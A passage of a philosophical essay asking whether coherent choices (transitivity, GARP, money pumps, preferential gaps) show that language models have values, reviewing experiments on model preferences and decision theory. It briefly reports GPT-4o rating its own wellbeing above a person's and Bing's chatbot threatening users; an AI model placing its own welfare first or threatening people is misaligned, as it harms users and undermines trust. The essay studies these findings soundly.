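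In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* (Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues, 2013), 40 female fish each made a series of choices between males of different sizes, and 90 per cent of them chose transitively. With three males, a fish choosing at random would be transitive three times in four, so the test was easy to pass. But if all 40 fish had chosen at random, the chance of 36 or more being transitive would have been less than 2 per cent.

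*C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, meets a more demanding standard. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, used a microfluidic device to offer worms two kinds of bacteria in varying proportions that stood in for prices and budgets. The worms' choices satisfied GARP, and a utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted them well. The researchers also identified part of the mechanism. A moving worm swings its head from side to side and bends further towards the side where the attractive chemical is getting stronger. They call the worm rational in a technical sense, which they say "neither presupposes nor establishes psychological rationality".

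Someone who thinks coherent preferences are sufficient for values could accept that animals such as worms have values. Worms need food and grow faster on better food, and under some theories of desire their behaviour is a simple kind of valuing. Attributing values to a worm is more plausible than attributing them to the alphabetical program, because things can go well or badly for a worm. But then the worm's needs make the attribution plausible, rather than its coherence, since the program's choices are at least as coherent and it has no needs.

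### Reporting a ranking instead of having one

None of these choosers is much like a language model, which responds to what a question means. A closer case is a model that ranks cities by population. If it knows the figures, its answers are complete and transitive. They are also monotone, because adding people to a city never makes the model less likely to pick it. The ranking depends on content too, since the model responds to facts about the cities and ignores their names. Although this has the form of a preference ranking, it expresses a belief about population, and nobody would conclude from it that the model wants cities to be large.

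Chawla and colleagues asked the same models about city populations, jokes and moral dilemmas in the same way, and the statistics alone don't show which questions called for a value judgement. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, their analysis finds a single ranking of the jokes and a single ranking of the cities. For OLMo 3 7B, it finds nearly five rankings of the cities but only about two and a half of the moral dilemmas.

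The obvious reply is that the question about cities didn't ask for a preference. Sufficiency might apply only to coherent answers to questions like "Which would you prefer?". This excludes the city ranking, but a model can also treat a question about preference as a question of fact. Imagine two models. The first cares about outcomes to various degrees. The second estimates the average rating out of ten that people would give each outcome, and picks the one with the higher estimate:

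| Outcome | How much the first model cares | Rating the second model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A town gets clean water | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| A library reopens | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Someone receives a pet parrot | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A train runs late | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No set of choices among outcomes, however large, could distinguish the two models. They give the same answer to every forced choice, and if their scores are equally noisy, their answers also vary on the same pairs. When people would rate two wells above one, both models prefer two. If both average their scores over a gamble's possible outcomes, they also make the same choices between gambles. Both name the clean water when an open question asks which outcome they would choose, and a linear probe could recover the scores from either model.

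The second model avoids cycles because it predicts one rating per outcome. If it predicted a separate majority vote for each pair, it could run into Condorcet's paradox and produce cycles. Accurate reports about a single quantity can't form cycles, because the quantity's values have an order. Some evidence suggests that training for accuracy also makes a model more consistent. Andrews describes a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues trained a language model to forecast events and rewarded it for its results. The model's forecasts contradicted each other less often, although the training did not target consistency.

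Wasson and colleagues write that a model whose choices fit a ranking may have produced them by "a process devoid of moral content". They therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for moral competence, which also requires a model to respond to the morally relevant features of a case. The second model would be a problem even for that stricter standard. It responds to suffering, fairness and the number of lives at stake because the people whose ratings it predicts do.

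A defender of sufficiency might say that a system which always acts on other people's preferences therefore values satisfying those preferences. Similarly, a civil servant who carries out the public's wishes, whatever they are, could be said to value serving the public. But this is different from valuing the particular things the public wants. If public opinion turned against libraries, she would close them without regret, and anyone who had inferred from her record that she cared about libraries would have been wrong.

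A stronger reply is that some answers don't match what most people want. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which is hard to explain as a prediction of majority opinion. Such answers are evidence against the simplest version of the second model, but they don't show that GPT-4o cares about its wellbeing, because a predictor's mistakes would also look like preferences of its own. It may also be predicting something other than majority opinion. Science fiction contains many machines that put their own survival first, and a model that predicted how an artificial intelligence in a story would answer might give GPT-4o's answer.

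An observer could tell both models that the public had lost interest in libraries, without changing the outcomes. The second model would then rank the library lower, but the first might not. However, a model that cared about pleasing the public would also rank it lower.

This problem is especially pressing for language models because developers first train them to predict what people write. That training directly encourages a model to learn which outcomes people favour, but does not encourage it as directly to favour any outcome itself. Later training might change this. Until there is evidence that it does, passing a coherence test is considerably weaker evidence of values, because a system that only predicts human preferences would often pass without having any values.

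### Whose values would they be?

A model can also predict how one particular character would answer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that chatbots do this in every conversation. A hidden introduction describes one of the speakers, perhaps as a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as someone fitting that description would. The role can change as the conversation goes on. Soon after Microsoft added a version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that the chatbot had threatened them or declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that such conversations had come to follow familiar stories about rejected lovers and rogue machines.

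"Role-Play with Large Language Models" distinguishes the characters a language model plays from the simulator, which is the model together with the software that draws words from it. A character can appear to have preferences, but the simulator has no "beliefs, preferences, or goals of its own".

In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot that agrees to think of an object usually doesn't settle on one. It makes each answer fit the earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player asks for that last reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Its answers were consistent even though it had no object in mind. Aguiar and Kashaev's simulated buyers work in much the same way, since each new purchase only has to agree with the old ones.

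This can't fully explain the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found. They asked their questions separately, so the model couldn't make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones. They also asked each question many times, like the player who requests the last reply again, and GPT-4o gave the same answer about nine times in ten. Whatever produces the ranking must be present in all those conversations. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants. Most of the models in the value experiments had received that training, and the assistant character it produces is the most likely common factor.

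A defender of sufficiency can argue that if the assistant character appears across conversations, favours honesty in all of them, and determines what the software does, then its attitude to honesty fits the working definition of a value. On this view, asking whether anything behind the character really cares is like asking what a person values apart from her character. Most people also acquire their values partly by imitation and reward, and we don't usually conclude that they are only acting.

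Shanahan and colleagues concede part of this. They write that when a chatbot can affect the world through its users or through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". They are concerned with whether such a system is safe and trustworthy, and for that purpose they are right, because a system that only plays an agent can do as much harm as one that is an agent. But that harm wouldn't show that the system has the values it acts out.

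The more serious difficulty for the defender is that coherence doesn't distinguish the default character from an assigned one, such as the simulated Sanders and Trump in Mazeika and colleagues' study. The defender can add that only the default character counts, but this requires the ranking to appear without a prompt and to return when the role ends. An assigned character can be perfectly coherent without meeting that new condition.

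If there are values, they must also belong to something, and there are at least three candidates:

- **The weights.** These are the billions of numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same in every conversation. But the same weights produce the assistant, Sanders and Trump, whose rankings conflict. As a single chooser, the weights are badly incoherent.
- **The assistant character.** It recurs across conversations and has a fairly stable ranking. The problem is to say when it is the same character. By Mazeika's account, models trade lives at very different rates when they reason before answering, and it isn't obvious whether this is one character with two opinions.
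- **One conversation.** A character that emerges in a single exchange may be coherent throughout and quite unlike the default. But it ends with the exchange, so its attitudes are hardly lasting.

The coherence test depends on the choice of bearer. If the answer in one conversation is the library and in another the parrot, the answers conflict only if the same chooser gave both, since two people can disagree without being irrational. Andrews gives the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and tests consistency within that role, because it isn't clear that a forecaster and an economist should agree. This is sensible, but a researcher has to decide who is answering before she can measure coherence, so she can't use the measurement to decide who is answering.

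Andrews reports that when Wen (2025) assigned models expert roles, such as economist or biotechnology specialist, their choices satisfied GARP substantially less often. This slightly favours the view that the default assistant character is the chooser, since it may be more consistent than the roles it takes on. But the difference could also exist only because training gave the model more practice in the default role.

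### Consistency as a training target

Consistency was a by-product in the cases so far, except in the simulated buyers, but developers could also train for it directly. Aguiar and Kashaev did something close to this with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that predicts how series of numbers will continue. They trained it further on the purchases of their 50,000 simulated buyers, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. They then tested it on 154 people who had each divided a budget among three goods on 50 occasions in an earlier laboratory experiment. The model received a person's first 35 purchases and the prices for the following occasions, and had to predict what the person bought on those occasions.

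The extra training reduced the error in the next predicted basket by 31 per cent, and the average error over the next five, ten or fifteen baskets by 17 to 18 per cent. At ten baskets, predictions improved for 121 of the 154 people. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP over all 50 purchases, so training on perfectly consistent buyers improved the model's predictions for a group in which most people were inconsistent.

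Much of the improvement might come from the model learning that people buy less of a good when its price rises, rather than from consistency. By Becker's result, the model would also have learned this from buyers who spent at random. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model with the original version and with random guesses, but not with a version trained on such buyers.

Whatever the cause, the training didn't give Chronos-2 a preference for any of the three goods. The model continues each of the 154 people's records in that person's own pattern, much as a language model's answers follow the character in its prompt. The researchers didn't test whether the predictions satisfy GARP. If the predictions do satisfy it, the model is a coherent predictor of other people's choices, like the one described in the comparison of two models.

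In the training that Andrews proposes, the target is consistency in a language model's own answers. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, put them to the model, compute how far the answers are from satisfying the axioms, and add that distance to the quantity that training tries to reduce. There are three such penalties. The first applies to probabilities and measures how much a clever bettor could be certain of winning from the model:

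L = max over b of [ min over states ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather 0.5. A bettor who stakes half a unit against each wins 0.1 whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.1. The second penalty, for purchases, is 1 minus the consistency score, so the fruit buyer who scored 0.8 would get a penalty of 0.2. The third depends on whether one set of beliefs and one utility function fit a series of investments.

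Andrews proves that the penalties have the properties required for training, but he reports no training experiment. Aguiar and Kashaev doubt that the approach will be simple in practice. They warn that such a penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways and that the usual measure of how far purchases depart from GARP is sensitive to the design of the test.

Would this kind of training create values, or only tidy the answers? The penalties themselves are neutral about content. In the weather example, the model can reach zero by changing its probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0.01 and 0.99. Preferences work in the same way. A model that prefers water to the library, the library to the parrot and the parrot to water can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three answers:

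- Reverse the third, and the ranking is water, library, parrot.
- Reverse the first, and it is library, parrot, water.
- Reverse the second, and it is parrot, water, library.

A consistency penalty is the same for all three, and it would stay the same if the model switched to alphabetical order. Andrews therefore doesn't want these penalties to be the only training signal.

Something other than the penalty must therefore determine the ranking. A person who discovers that two of her commitments conflict may think about which matters more to her, and her values may become clearer. If a model already had attitudes that its answers expressed imperfectly, consistency training might strengthen them in a similar way. But training makes whatever changes most easily lower the penalty. In a model without attitudes, it would just make the answers more consistent, and both models would then pass the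 same tests.

Training language models to be consistent would make their coherence weaker evidence that they have values. If this training led systems without values to pass a coherence test as often as systems with values, passing the test would no longer be evidence of having values.

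## Do money pumps and utility theorems show that values require coherence?

Coherence might be necessary for a system to have values, even if it isn't sufficient. Two ideas from decision theory seem to support this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem connects consistent preferences with maximising expected utility. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that a trader can get an agent with inconsistent preferences to pay and get nothing in return, using only trades the agent wants to make.

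### Four axioms and a utility function

In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Write X ≻ Y if an agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. Let pX + (1 − p)Z be a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms. Two are completeness (X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X) and transitivity (if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z), which here apply to lotteries. The other two are:

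- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both options leaves a preference in place. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p above 0 and up to 1.
- Continuity: a small enough chance of something much better or much worse does not overturn a preference. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

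An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome o a number, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) · u(o)

where P_X(o) is the probability of o under lottery X. Such an agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, so its preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility. Like Afriat's theorem, this one proves only that a fitting function exists, and the program that sorts outcomes alphabetically satisfies its axioms.

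The theorem also implies that if an agent violates any of the axioms, no such function represents its preferences. To conclude that the agent has no values, we would also have to assume that having values means having such a function. Two examples from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fullest defence of the axioms, make that assumption hard to believe.

In one, a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she now risks getting nothing either way. If u($0) is 0, her preferences require

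u($1m) > ½ u($3m) and ⅓ u($3m) > ⅔ u($1m).

Multiplying the second inequality by 3/2 gives ½ u($3m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. She violates independence, because the second pair of lotteries comes from mixing a one-in-three chance of $0 into each lottery in the first pair.

In the other example, someone prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. This violates continuity. Gustafsson argues that both people are irrational, but they clearly have values. The second person violates continuity because she values her life so highly.

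### Three dollars for nothing

A money pump is meant to show what is wrong with violating an axiom. Suppose an agent prefers a kayak to a bicycle, the bicycle to a guitar, and the guitar to the kayak, each by more than a dollar. The agent starts with the kayak and $10, and a trader charges a dollar for each swap.

| Swap | Why the agent accepts | What it then has |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Kayak, $10 |
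| Kayak for guitar | Prefers C to A | Guitar, $9 |
| Guitar for bicycle | Prefers B to C | Bicycle, $8 |
| Bicycle for kayak | Prefers A to B | Kayak, $7 |

The agent has its original kayak back but is three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps. If the agent had refused every swap, it would have the same kayak and more money. Its strategy was dominated, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

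Gustafsson doesn't find this version convincing, because an agent that knows about the offers in advance can escape. It can foresee that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with the kayak and $7. It prefers the guitar and $9, so it stops after the first swap. He therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent starts with the kayak again, and now it can:

1. pay a dollar to keep the kayak and end the offers;
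2. if it declines, swap the kayak for the bicycle and end the offers;
3. if it declines that too, swap the kayak for the guitar or keep the kayak.

At the last step it would take the guitar. Declining the bicycle at the second step therefore means getting the guitar, so it would take the bicycle. So at the first step it is choosing between the bicycle and the kayak minus a dollar. It prefers the kayak minus a dollar and pays, although it could have kept the kayak for free by declining every offer.

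The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent can consider the whole series of offers instead of treating each choice as its last. Gustafsson's reordered pump already allows for an agent that looks ahead. The agent could still escape by resolving at the start to decline every offer and sticking to that plan. But at the last step it would have to keep the kayak even though it prefers the guitar, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. If the agent changes its preferences to make the plan easier to follow, he counts that as support for his conclusion, because the agent had to give up its original preferences.

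The agent could also say that ending up with the kayak minus a dollar is a different outcome when it could have kept the kayak for free, and that this outcome is worse than the bicycle. Gustafsson replies that two outcomes count as the same whenever it would be irrational not to be indifferent between them, and that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. As Sen argued about choices in general, we can't find an inconsistency without a view about which differences it is reasonable to care about.

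### An agent with something to lose

Gustafsson presents his argument as one about rationality. He writes that it "does not aim to show that having acyclic preferences is useful", and he thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever offer the trades.

The money-pump argument can't show that an incoherent agent has no values, because it assumes the agent has preferences. The agent accepts each swap because it prefers what it will get, and it loses out because it would rather keep its money. Gustafsson's definitions even require the option that costs extra to be worse in a dimension the agent cares about.

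In his opening story, set in 1955, a dean offers an academic three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers each post to the one just below it because the extra prestige is worth $500 in salary to him. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes the academic has his original offer and has lost $60. It is easy to see that he values money and prestige. His preferences form a cycle because he weighs the two differently when the difference in salary is large.

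Customers can empty a faulty change machine that gives out five quarters for every dollar. Its owner loses money, but the machine, unlike the academic, has no point of view from which anything has gone wrong. If a language model's choices form a cycle, a trader might be able to exploit them in the same way, but we still wouldn't know whether the model resembles the academic or the machine.

Someone who thinks values require coherence could reply that cyclic preferences aren't really preferences, as Davidson's comparison with length suggests. But then they couldn't use the money pump to support their view, because the agent in it would have no preferences to exploit.

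A weaker reply is that an agent needs some consistency before it can lose anything. The academic always prefers more money to less, all else being equal. If his attitude to money changed from one moment to the next, it would be hard to say that the dean had harmed him. This is reasonable, but it requires only some stable preferences, which is much less than a complete and transitive ranking.

### Is there pressure to become coherent?

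Money pumps might still support the evidential claim that incoherent choices suggest a lack of values. If cyclic preferences lead to losses, agents with values should tend to notice and remove the cycles, so a capable system whose cycles persisted would be less likely to have values.

Grace has asked whether an incoherent entity has any stronger reason to become more coherent than less. From its own point of view, the money it lost paid for improvements. It prefers the kayak with $10 to the kayak with $7, but it also preferred the result of every swap. Why should the first comparison, rather than the others, make it change its preferences?

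Grace also argues that a single inconsistency can spread to other preferences. Suppose an entity is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to it, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. By trading at one rate and then the other, the entity can reach any combination of apples and dollars without making a trade it minds. It then seems implicitly indifferent between all of them, much as a contradiction in logic implies every statement. Such an entity could equally judge it better to become more coherent or less coherent.

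This argument is weaker than it seems, because it links the indifferences together by assuming transitivity, which the entity's preferences violate. If asked directly, the entity may still prefer $2 to $1. Grace herself observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. She asks for an explanation of both observations that would also apply to AI minds unlike ours.

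It is plausible that people make their preferences more coherent for practical reasons. Someone notices that she keeps losing money, decides which of her preferences she trusts most, and revises the others. But she has to notice the loss and care about it, and the revision has to be worth the effort. Working out consistent values for thousands of outcomes could take more effort than avoiding an occasional bad trade is worth.

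In most of the experiments on language models, the model answered each question separately and had nothing at stake, so even a model with values would have had no occasion to correct its inconsistencies. Cyclic preferences in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model has no values.

### Preferences with gaps

Cycles violate transitivity, but an agent can also be incoherent because its preferences are incomplete. The philosopher Elliot Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). Someone might not prefer either one. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg (A+). She prefers A+ to A, so if she were indifferent between A and B, she would also prefer A+ to B. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap between A and B.

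The test gives the opposite result for two jars that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a bill to one jar, she prefers that jar, so she was indifferent between the two before.

A gap exists when someone compares two options and still ranks neither at least as high as the other. Someone who hasn't yet compared two options may still have a preference between them, because Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to form a psychologically real ranking of the options when comparing them. He compares this to a calculator, which can work out a sum without having stored the answer.

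Language models could have gaps in their preferences that the usual experiments would miss. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted GPT-4o's habit of answering "A" to a choice between $3,000 and a car as near-indifference, but the other sums they tried, $1,000 and $10,000, are too far from $3,000 to distinguish indifference from a gap. If the model were exactly indifferent at $3,000, a slightly larger sum should make it prefer the money, although a small change could be hard to detect in noisy answers. If it kept answering "A" at every sum from $2,000 to $8,000, that would look more like a gap. A strong bias towards the first option could also produce this pattern, so researchers would have to measure the bias separately.

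A gap in someone's preferences doesn't suggest that they lack values. The woman choosing between the egg and the album may care a great deal about both but have no common scale for comparing their worth.

### Can an agent with gaps avoid losing out?

Many writers on AI risk have claimed that, according to certain theorems, any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and argues that none of them establishes this:

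- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar results by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey show when a utility function represents an agent's preferences. They have nothing to do with dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show that a bettor can guarantee a profit from someone whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability. Cox's theorem also concerns degrees of belief. Neither restricts preferences.
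- The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

A money pump for incomplete preferences would have to fill this gap. Suppose the woman has the egg (A). A trader offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for A−, the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so she might accept both trades and end up with A− when she could have kept A. But her preferences don't require her to accept them.

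Thornley suggests that she follow the rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she will refuse A− and keep the album. The rule doesn't require her to act against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A− to the album.

This holds more generally if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it ruled out Y because she prefers X to Y, while she also prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she prefers X to both, so she would have foreseen this choice and kept X.

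Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for gaps, in which the agent has to decide whether to take four successive offers:

1. A−, the egg minus a dollar;
2. A−−, the egg minus two dollars;
3. B, the album;
4. B−, the album minus a dollar.

If the agent accepts an offer, the offers end. If it declines all four, it keeps the egg. At the last step it has no preference between the egg and B−, so it might choose either. Declining the album at the third step therefore risks getting B− and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so a cautious agent takes the album. This means that declining A−− at the second step leads to the album, and since the agent has no preference between the two, it might choose either. Declining A− at the first step therefore risks getting A−− and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. The cautious agent takes A−, and so pays a dollar for the egg it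 already had.

Thornley's rule prevents this too. An agent that has declined the album won't take B−, and one that has declined A− won't take A−−, so it can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He objects that options no longer available are sunk costs, and that it is hard to see why deviating would be irrational. That objection bears on what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking whether exploitation gives us reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences. An agent that follows his rule will avoid the loss even if breaking the rule would not be irrational.

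Rohin Shah, who had earlier argued that any behaviour fits some utility function, replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, and proved a short theorem of his own. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no trader can profit from a series of moves that returns the agent to its starting point. Then if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it must require payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only cyclic preferences, not incomplete ones. Shah agreed that completeness was a questionable assumption, and had already argued that coherence arguments don't require an agent to have preferences at all. An entity with no preferences can't lose by its own standards, so being safe from money pumps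 isn't evidence of having values either.

*Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay, presents the most detailed challenge to Thornley. It treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function, and argues that such agents will tend to commit themselves in advance, or modify themselves, in ways that complete their preferences. Suppose the group has a mushroom pizza, and all its members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. A trader offers to swap the mushroom for anchovy, and would then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If any member can veto a trade for a pizza it likes less, the group may refuse the anchovy and never get the pepperoni. If the members agreed in advance to accept the anchovy some of the time, they would have a chance of getting the pepperoni.

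In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that a broader version of his rule, which he calls the Caprice Rule, has the same advantage without completing the preferences. An agent that knows it will be offered pepperoni later will accept the anchovy first. John Wentworth, who co-wrote the essay, objected that an agent may look ahead without knowing which trades will be available. Thornley answered that it can use probabilities. Suppose there is an even chance that pepperoni will be offered later, and the agent would accept it with probability p. Taking the anchovy is then a lottery with a p/2 chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with the mushroom pizza, and it won't pick the one it likes less. If it has no idea that pepperoni might be offered, it may miss out, but it won't know that it did, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

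Another participant objected that the Caprice Rule itself completes an agent's preferences over time, because each option the agent turns down restricts its later choices. Thornley agreed that this could happen after a wide enough range of choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

He also conceded that a designer who can foresee which trades are likely might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, and that training might make this hard to avoid. That is a reason to expect some trained systems to have complete preferences, but not to think that a system with gaps in its preferences has no values. In the pizza example, the group prefers pepperoni to mushroom before it makes any commitment, and it commits in order to satisfy that preference.

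## Can a system with inconsistent choices still have values?

Donald Davidson argued that we can understand someone as having beliefs and desires only if most of them fit together. If a creature's choices conflicted everywhere, nothing it did would count as preferring one thing to another, so we couldn't attribute even badly organised values to it. This reason for thinking that values require consistency is separate from the argument that inconsistent choices can lose an agent money.

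### Why an attitude can't stand alone

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, uses the belief that it is about to rain as an example. Someone who believes this and wants to stay dry will tend to act on it, for example by carrying an umbrella. If she wanted to stay dry but left her umbrella at home, hung out the washing and looked surprised at the first drops, we would doubt that she had believed it. An attitude's links to other attitudes and to action help make it the attitude it is. Someone can still have the attitude if any one of these links fails, but not if they all do.

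In *Mental Events*, Davidson compares this with measuring length, which depends on a rule and a test. The rule is that "longer than" is transitive. Suppose the test is that x is longer than y if it extends past y when they lie side by side. Together, the rule and the test predict that we will never find three sticks where the first extends past the second, the second past the third, and the third past the first. If we seemed to find three such sticks, we could give up the rule, but then the idea of length would no longer apply. We could also decide that the test was bad, or that the sticks weren't rigid and had changed between comparisons. Davidson thinks nothing forces us to choose any one of these answers.

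When a person's choices form a cycle, her preferences may not be transitive, they may have changed between questions, or her choices may be a poor test of what she prefers. A cycle in a language model's answers therefore doesn't show by itself that the model lacks preferences.

### Mostly consistent, or free of cycles?

Davidson's argument could support either a global claim, that a system has values only if its choices are mostly consistent, or a local claim, that it has values only if its choices contain no cycles.

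The comparison with length suggests the local claim. Davidson says that, given some further assumptions about measurement, a single circle of sticks, each longer than the next, would leave no consistent way to rank any object by length. If preferences were as fragile, one cycle would leave a chooser with no preferences, and none of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested would have any, because each produced at least one cycle.

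But Davidson doesn't hold people to that standard. He says that intelligibility is "a matter of degree" and that there is no definite list of principles every agent must obey. He imagines a renter who can have a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because each step up costs only $200. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is too much extra. When Davidson asks which she would take if all three were available, she says the large one, because she prefers the small one to it only when the medium one isn't available.

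Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining why this is irrational. He answers that he shouldn't have asked her to accept the principles of decision theory, because anyone who has attitudes already conforms to them most of the time. If she violates one of these principles, she departs from her own standards. Davidson's account of irrationality therefore assumes that an agent with cyclic preferences still has values, so it supports only the global claim.

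*The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, a chapter of a philosophical work on rationality, argues for something closer to the local claim. A man called Rex ranks three options in a circle because he has forgotten his first two rankings by the time he makes the third. According to the chapter, Rex prefers every option to every other, so none ranks above the rest. But Rex made only three comparisons, and the three opposite preferences follow from them only if we assume transitivity, which is the principle in dispute. Even if he has no ranking of these three options, he may have clear preferences about everything else.

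Wasson and colleagues make a similar argument about measurement. They imagine a model that helps select military targets of equal importance. Striking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of numbers can represent how wrong each strike is. The model can't have been choosing whichever strike avoids the greater wrong, even if it explains each answer sensibly. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when no ranking could have produced a model's choices, we aren't justified in saying that it weighs moral values.

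This claim is local, since one cycle is enough. It is correct for a chooser that weighs values by putting every option on a single scale. We need to look at how cycles arise to see whether choosers can weigh values in other ways.

### People who choose in circles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that under the right conditions people make predictable cyclic choices. His best-known experiment used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, and each later one offered slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the odds as a shaded slice of a disc, without numbers. Neighbouring slices looked almost the same, so some participants chose the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles was obvious, so for that pair they chose the better odds. They preferred the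 first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

Tversky chose eight participants from a larger group because their early choices suggested this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how common the pattern is. His analysis also remained controversial. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that it did not allow participants to have different true preference orders.

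*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that most such evidence, including Tversky's, is compatible with transitive preferences that vary. A participant's ranking may change over time without ever containing a cycle. The options she chooses most often from each pair can then form a cycle, as the three rankings of water, library and parrot did in the earlier example of Condorcet's paradox. Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the violations. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations in which people weigh an option's good features against its bad ones with explanations in which they don't.

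Language models met the mixture standard, which is based on Regenwetter and colleagues' idea, in only 13 of 60 sets. But people and models are tested differently, so this result alone doesn't show that models are less coherent than people. Researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from a limited number of repeated choices, so their tests must allow for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues read each model's probabilities directly and counted violations of any size. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 break the mixture rule, but a person who had them might choose the favoured option 20, 20 and 19 times out of 20. No statistical test could establish from those answers that she had broken the rule.

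People can also be inconsistent without making repeated choices. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared bets that offered a good chance of a small prize with bets that offered a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. For example, someone might price the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $6, yet choose the safer one. If these prices express what the bets are worth to her, she should prefer the riskier bet. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding as a problem for economics by running experiments with real money and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted.

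The people in these experiments clearly wanted more money rather than less, but they seemed to lack a ranking of the bets that stayed the same no matter how the experimenter asked about them.

These results count against the claim that values require coherence, whichever interpretation of Tversky's gambles is right. If some people have cyclic preferences, an agent can have values without being transitive. If people's preferences are always transitive but keep changing, an agent with values can still fail a test for a single ranking in her choices. A defender of the claim can point out that all these bets were close in value and that nobody's preferences cycle between a kayak and an asteroid impact. That is true, but it supports only the global version of the claim and concedes the local one.

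### Cycles that survive reflection

Tversky's participants might have changed their choices after thinking about them. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that some cyclic preferences would remain after reflection, because "better than" is not transitive.

A year of agony seems less bad than a hundred years of very slightly milder pain. If we keep making the pain a little milder and much longer, each outcome seems worse than the one before, until we reach a mild headache of enormous length. Yet many people judge that headache less bad than the year of agony, which makes the judgments cyclic.

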